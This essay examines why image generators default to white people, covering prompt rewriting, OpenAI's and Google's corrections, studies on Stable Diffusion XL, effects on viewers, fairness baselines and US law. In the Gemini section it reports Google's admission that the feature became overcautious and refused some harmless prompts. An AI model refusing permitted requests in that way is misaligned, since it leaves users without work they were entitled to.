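To test whether the rewriting caused clichés in the images, the team gave the original prompts and GPT Image 1.5's rewritten versions to two open models that have no rewriting step, SDXL Lightning and Flux 2 Dev. A vision-language model described the images, and the team scored how far the descriptions for each country relied on a few distinctive terms that recurred across unrelated prompts. With the rewritten prompts, the average score rose from 0.75 to 0.86 in SDXL Lightning and from 0.85 to 0.98 in Flux. Kangaroos became distinctive of Australia only with the rewritten prompts, while bindis and dhotis were distinctive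 of India even with the originals.

Each image model received both versions of every prompt, so this is good evidence that rewriting caused the difference. The test used only one rewriter, the small language model GPT-5.4 nano, and English prompts for four countries. A smaller test on Switzerland found a difference in the same direction.

The study measured cultural stereotyping and did not count the races of the people in the images, so it is only indirect evidence about the default white pattern. Its published examples show that rewriters handle race differently. DALL-E 3's rewriter expanded "a family" into an East Asian mother, a white father, and Black, South Asian and Middle Eastern children. Imagen 4's rewriter expanded "a couple" into a man and a woman on a beach and described their hair and clothes but not their race, so the image model had to supply it.

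Two examples are too few to show how often each rewriter names a race. But the team released the rewritten prompts, including those for the 280 plain prompts in each system. Anyone could count the mentions of race in these 840 or so texts to find *r* and *q* in the formula above for all three systems, at least for everyday scenes.

Developers who use GPT Image 1.5 can choose which language model rewrites the prompts. Two audits of the same image model could therefore find different racial mixes because they used different rewriters.

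### When the rewriter leaves race open

Baum and Villasenor (2024), in *Rendering misrepresentation*, examined DALL-E 3's rewritten prompts and images in March and April 2024. When they asked for "a group of rich people", the rewriter produced text about "a diverse group", but it didn't mention diversity when they asked for "rich people". They concluded that the words "a group of" triggered the correction.

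The correction was weak even then, as slightly fewer than half of the 20 images of "a group of rich people" showed any variety of skin tones. The word "diverse" still leaves the choice of people to the image model, whereas the rewritten "family" prompt specified everyone's race.

They also generated 20 images of "a successful person". None of the 20 rewritten prompts mentioned ethnicity, gender or age, yet every image showed a young man who appeared white. That result would be unlikely if the true white share were below about 86%. This is some of the clearest evidence that the white default in DALL-E 3 came from the image model, because the researchers could read the text it received. However, the text mentioned a tailored suit and a city office, which may have made a white man more likely.

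### OpenAI's corrections

OpenAI has been adjusting its defaults since July 2022, when it announced a technique in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* for prompts that describe a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". OpenAI applied it "at the system level" so that the images would reflect the diversity of the world's population, but didn't explain how it worked.

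According to OpenAI, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. It is hard to judge the resulting mix without the starting rate, because a rise from 1% to 12% and a rise from 8% to 96% would both be twelvefold.

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) explains the correction for DALL-E 3 in more detail. In an early trial, the people in the images tended to be white, young and female, so OpenAI changed ChatGPT's instructions for rewriting prompts to make it describe more varied people. The new instructions raised the system's score for matching the behaviour OpenAI wanted from 60.8 to 64.0. Having a second language model rewrite the prompt again raised the score to 75.3 or 77.1, depending on the model. OpenAI launched with the new instructions alone, citing trade-offs between speed, performance and user experience.

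Rewriting also caused new errors. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes that should have had none, or gave human features to things that weren't human. Racial words could also affect the wrong person. When a prompt described an Asian guitarist beside a violinist of unspecified race, DALL-E 3 tended to make the violinist look Asian too, but the word "African" did not have the same effect.

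Later measurements of DALL-E 3 vary widely. They include the 2024 count of prompts about "a human", Baum and Villasenor's test, and OpenAI's test for the GPT-4o addendum. *Gender Disparities in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images of Hospital Leadership* (Gisselbaek, Berger-Estilita and colleagues, 2025) adds an October 2024 count of images of hospital executives, which two human reviewers labelled.

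| What the DALL-E 3 prompts asked for | Images | White share |
|---|---|---|
| "A human" | 1,016 | 48.9% |
| "A successful person" | 20 | 100% |
| Four kinds of hospital executive | 400 | 94.5% |
| Individuals, such as "a doctor" | not reported | 90% |
| Groups, such as three construction workers | not reported | 81% |

The 48.9% figure is the outlier, perhaps because the rewriter named races more often for those prompts or because OpenAI changed its instructions between the tests. The correction evidently didn't work for many ordinary requests. In OpenAI's test of individuals, the share of Black people rounded to 0%, even though the prompts went through ChatGPT.

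In that test, the white share on the same prompts for individuals was 90% for DALL-E 3 and 67% for GPT-4o's image generator. The share therefore fell from one OpenAI generator to the next, though separate studies with different prompts might suggest that it rose. OpenAI changed both the architecture and the training between the two, so the improvement can't be credited to any single correction.

The racial mix varied widely between prompts, which the averages don't show. OpenAI ran each prompt 20 times and checked whether all the people had the same racial label. With DALL-E 3, all 20 had the same label for 48% of the prompts for individuals. If every prompt had a 90% white share, all 20 people would be white for only about 12% of prompts (0.9^20). With GPT-4o, all 20 had the same label for 15% of the prompts, although a uniform 67% white share would have produced almost no such prompts.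 Some prompts therefore produced people of the same race nearly every time, even in the more varied generator. If "a human" was one of them, that would help explain why Sood saw almost only white men from a model whose average white share was 67%.

OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April, and its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), released in September, report how well the company blocks sexual, violent and other prohibited images. Neither gives figures on race, skin tone or gender. In March 2025 OpenAI promised to keep improving demographic representation over the following months, but readers can't tell from these cards whether it did.

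### Gemini in February 2024

The image feature that Google launched in its Gemini app in February 2024 overcorrected. Users showed that it drew racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War. According to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*, the images often downplayed or ignored white people. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people on 22 February, about three weeks after launch.

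Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people for requests such as football players or someone walking a dog, but that the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". He also said Gemini had become overcautious and refused some harmless prompts.

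Raghavan doesn't say whether "tuned" meant changing the image model's weights, rewriting prompts or both. The feature ran on Google's Imagen 2 model, and he describes the Gemini app as separate from the company's underlying models. That description is consistent with a change to the product rather than the model, but doesn't prove it. The episode is therefore strong evidence that a company can override a white default, but weaker evidence of how Google did it.

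OpenAI's tests suggest that image generators can draw more varied people and also become more accurate about history. The company checked prompts such as "the founding fathers", where the race of the people is a matter of record. GPT-4o's images matched expectations 97% of the time, against 92% for DALL-E 3, even though GPT-4o drew more varied people when the prompt left race open. OpenAI designed and scored this test itself, so it may have left out prompts that its models handle badly.

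Gisselbaek and colleagues report that Google relaunched the feature in August 2024, with Imagen 3. In their count of generated hospital executives that October, 51.5% of the people from Gemini were white, compared with 75.0% from Midjourney and 94.5% from DALL-E 3. They had no racial data on real hospital executives, so they couldn't tell which product came closest to the real proportion. Google's technical report, *Imagen 3* (2024), measured skin tone but not race. For general requests for people, the share of prompts whose images were all in the same broad skin tone band fell from 25.9% in Imagen 2 to 19.7% in Imagen 3. The equivalent share for gender fell further, from 50.0% to 15.5%.

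In Balestri's count, made 15 months after the hospital test and with a newer Google model, 95.9% of the people were white. A fairly mixed result from one Google product therefore can't be assumed to hold for the next. The prompts also differed, so the comparison doesn't prove that Google weakened its correction.

### How changeable the default is

These episodes are poor natural experiments because companies usually changed several things at once and kept the details private. Tests on an open model are easier to interpret. The most direct one is in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, for which AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) generated 10,000 images with Stable Diffusion XL from the prompt "a photo of a person". They labelled race with a classifier they had trained on FairFace photographs.

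The paper reports that 47% of the people were white, 33% Black, 5% Indian and 3% Asian. Its discussion says that the "vast majority" of the model's faces are white males, which contradicts these figures, since white people were the largest group but not a majority.

The 47% is also far below the 88.7% in the 2024 count for the same model. That count had no Latino or Middle Eastern categories, but this explains only part of the gap, since counting everyone in those two groups as white here would give 59%. The rest must come from the prompts, the generation settings or the labelling software, and nobody has run images from both sets of prompts through both classifiers to find out which.

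The researchers also labelled 88,714 faces from LAION-5B, the collection they treat as the model's training data. They kept only pictures with a word such as "person", "man" or "woman" attached. In this sample 63% of the faces were white, a larger share than in the model's images. The model apparently reduced the white majority in its data, though image generators may exaggerate one in other cases.

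SDXL-Inc corrects the mix in Stable Diffusion XL's pictures with 12 small sets of extra weights, one for each combination of six races and two genders. Each set was trained on pictures that Stable Diffusion XL itself had drawn when the prompt named that race and gender. For each request, the program picks one of the 12 sets at random, according to the shares the user wants. With equal shares as the target, SDXL-Inc drew all six races almost equally often for "a photo of a person". It also worked for occupations and traits that weren't in its training.

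They then tried a simpler method that used GPT-4 alongside the unmodified generator, and this also sharply reduced the racial skew. The white default in an open model can therefore be changed a great deal without modifying the model. Doing so reliably in a commercial product is harder, because the rewriter has to recognise which of millions of prompts leave race open.

Depicting each group equally often also doesn't ensure variety within the group. In Stable Diffusion XL's images, white faces differed most from one another and Middle Eastern faces least. Nearly all the Middle Eastern men had beards and traditional clothes. The researchers needed a second set of extra weights, trained on varied photographs, to reduce that similarity.

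### Whether the images change what viewers believe

The choice of default matters more if generated images affect how people see the world. AlDahoul and colleagues tested this in four preregistered experiments with US participants. In the experiment on race, people looked at six portraits of chefs, dietitians or journalists and noted each person's apparent age, gender and race. Then they estimated what percentage of people in that job in the US are white. The portraits showed either six white people or one person from each of six races. A separate group gave estimates without seeing any images.

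People who saw the mixed set gave lower estimates than those who saw no images. The all-white set had no significant effect. According to the abstract, inclusive images reduce racial and gender biases and non-inclusive ones increase them, but for race in occupations the experiment supports only the claim about inclusive images.

Non-inclusive images did have an effect in the other three experiments. People who saw six male accountants, for example, gave higher estimates of the share of men in that job. Those who saw only bearded Middle Eastern men, or only Middle Eastern women with head coverings, gave higher estimates of how common beards or head coverings are in those groups. Whether the researchers attributed the images to AI or to an artist made no significant difference in any of the four experiments.

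One explanation for the race result is that most participants already pictured white people in these jobs, so six more white faces gave them no new information. The experiment may also have been too small to detect a weaker effect, since the team planned its sample size to detect a medium-sized one.

The researchers treat a lower estimate of the white share as less biased, but if people's estimates without images were already at or below the true share, the mixed set made them less accurate. Everyone also answered shortly after labelling the race of six faces, which probably made them think about race more than ordinary browsing would. The experiments show that a few images can shift an estimate for a few minutes, but not whether years of seeing a white default would shift beliefs for longer.

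### What a neutral prompt should return

In 2022, OpenAI aimed for its images of people to reflect the world's population. This fits the literal meaning of "a person", which covers any human being, and it suits a product used in most countries. But a world mix would look wrong almost everywhere, because it wouldn't resemble the people that users in Lagos, Oslo or São Paulo see around them. By 2023, OpenAI had acknowledged that its default might not match the make-up of any particular culture or region.

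A national population is an easier baseline to check, because many countries publish figures by job and area. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* uses the US census for this reason, though only as a reference. However, it is hard to decide which country to use. Matching the workforce would also reproduce its inequalities, so a child from a group with few surgeons would see few surgeons from that group in the images. There are also no official figures on race for prompts such as "a smiling person".

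With equal shares, nobody has to choose a country or find statistics, and every group in the scheme appears regularly. *INFELM* (2025), which compares the fairness of several generators, treats a "flat" distribution across groups as ideal, and AlDahoul and colleagues call equal representation perhaps the most intuitive target. But each group's share depends on the choice of categories. White people should make up a sixth of the images under DeepFace's six categories but a quarter under a scheme with four. FairFace divides Asian people into two groups, which would give them two shares instead of one. People from groups outside the scheme might never appear.

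OpenAI's stated long-term goal is to match the user's location. Someone in Tokyo who asks for a person waiting for a train probably has a Japanese station in mind, so a picture that matches will be more useful. Baum and Villasenor make a similar point about street scenes in Tokyo and Reykjavik, although there the prompt names the city. But location is a poor guide to what many users want. A Black user in a mostly white town would get a white default even if the system worked as intended. The evidence on rewriting also suggests that if a company localises images by adding the user's country to the prompt, people in Finland may get snow in every picture.

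The mix of people in training data depends on who has internet access, whose pictures websites publish, and how developers choose and filter the data, so it isn't neutral. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, removing sexual and violent pictures left a model that sometimes drew more men and fewer women than one trained on the original data, and OpenAI had to compensate. Some people would still prefer developers to leave the mix alone, because then no company has to decide how many people of each race to show, and users get a record of what people have photographed and put online.

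The remaining position is that there should be no fixed target. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its figures don't imply a single correct balance. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, turn this idea into a working system that lets the user choose among equal shares, national or global statistics, and a custom mix. If the user wants US figures for "a doctor", a language model looks up the statistics, records its sources and how confident it is, and writes prompts in those proportions. In their example, 55.2% of the prompts would ask for a white doctor, 19.7% for an Asian doctor and 5.8% for a Black doctor. Anyone can then compare the stated target with the output:

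alignment error = sum over groups of (share in the images − target share)²

Nizam and Davis tested their system on 36 prompts with four image models, and skin tones generally moved towards the chosen target. The choice of target is explicit, so people who disagree with it can see what it is. But a product still has to draw someone for users who don't choose. When the language model finds no reliable statistics, as for "a smiling person", the system uses equal shares of six skin types unless the user has set something else. Those equal shares are also a fixed target, and most users would never open a settings menu for a prompt like "a person".

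I would favour different baselines for different products, but the choice matters less for the most extreme results. A white share of 96% is far above the world's, and also above that of the US (where a little under 60% of people are white and not Hispanic), any equal split and the 63% in the LAION-5B sample. Only a target based on an overwhelmingly white locality would come close. The choice matters much more for a generator like Stable Diffusion XL, whose white share of 47% is too high by some baselines and too low by others.

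### Legal limits in the United States

According to Mucher and colleagues, a US public body that required a particular racial mix would face two constitutional problems. The Supreme Court has called racial balancing, which means adjusting numbers to mirror the surrounding population, "patently unconstitutional". If a school district, for example, made AI companies meet demographic targets, a court might also see this as compelled speech, because it would force the companies to express a message they hadn't chosen. The government would then have to show that the rule was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which is difficult.

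The second problem seems more serious for image generators. As Mucher and colleagues explain, the constitutional limit on racial classification concerns sorting people to distribute benefits or burdens. University admissions distribute places, but a generated portrait doesn't take a place from anyone. Both limits also apply to what governments do or require, so they don't by themselves stop a company from choosing its own default.

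Measuring the mix carries less legal risk. Courts have long accepted testing for discrimination in housing and employment, and New York City requires annual bias audits of automated hiring tools. Mucher and colleagues argue that an audit for public purchasing would only disclose facts about a product and leave each institution to decide what counts as fair. No court appears to have ruled on such an audit of an image generator, so the legal argument still rests on an analogy with housing and employment.

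Federal purchasing policy has moved against demographic adjustments. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on "woke AI" in the federal government, which cites an AI model that changed the race or sex of popes, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in images. It directs agencies to buy only language models that meet principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order applies to what agencies buy and doesn't prohibit companies from adjusting the products they sell to the public. It addresses historical errors more clearly than it addresses prompts such as "a person", which have no historically correct answer.
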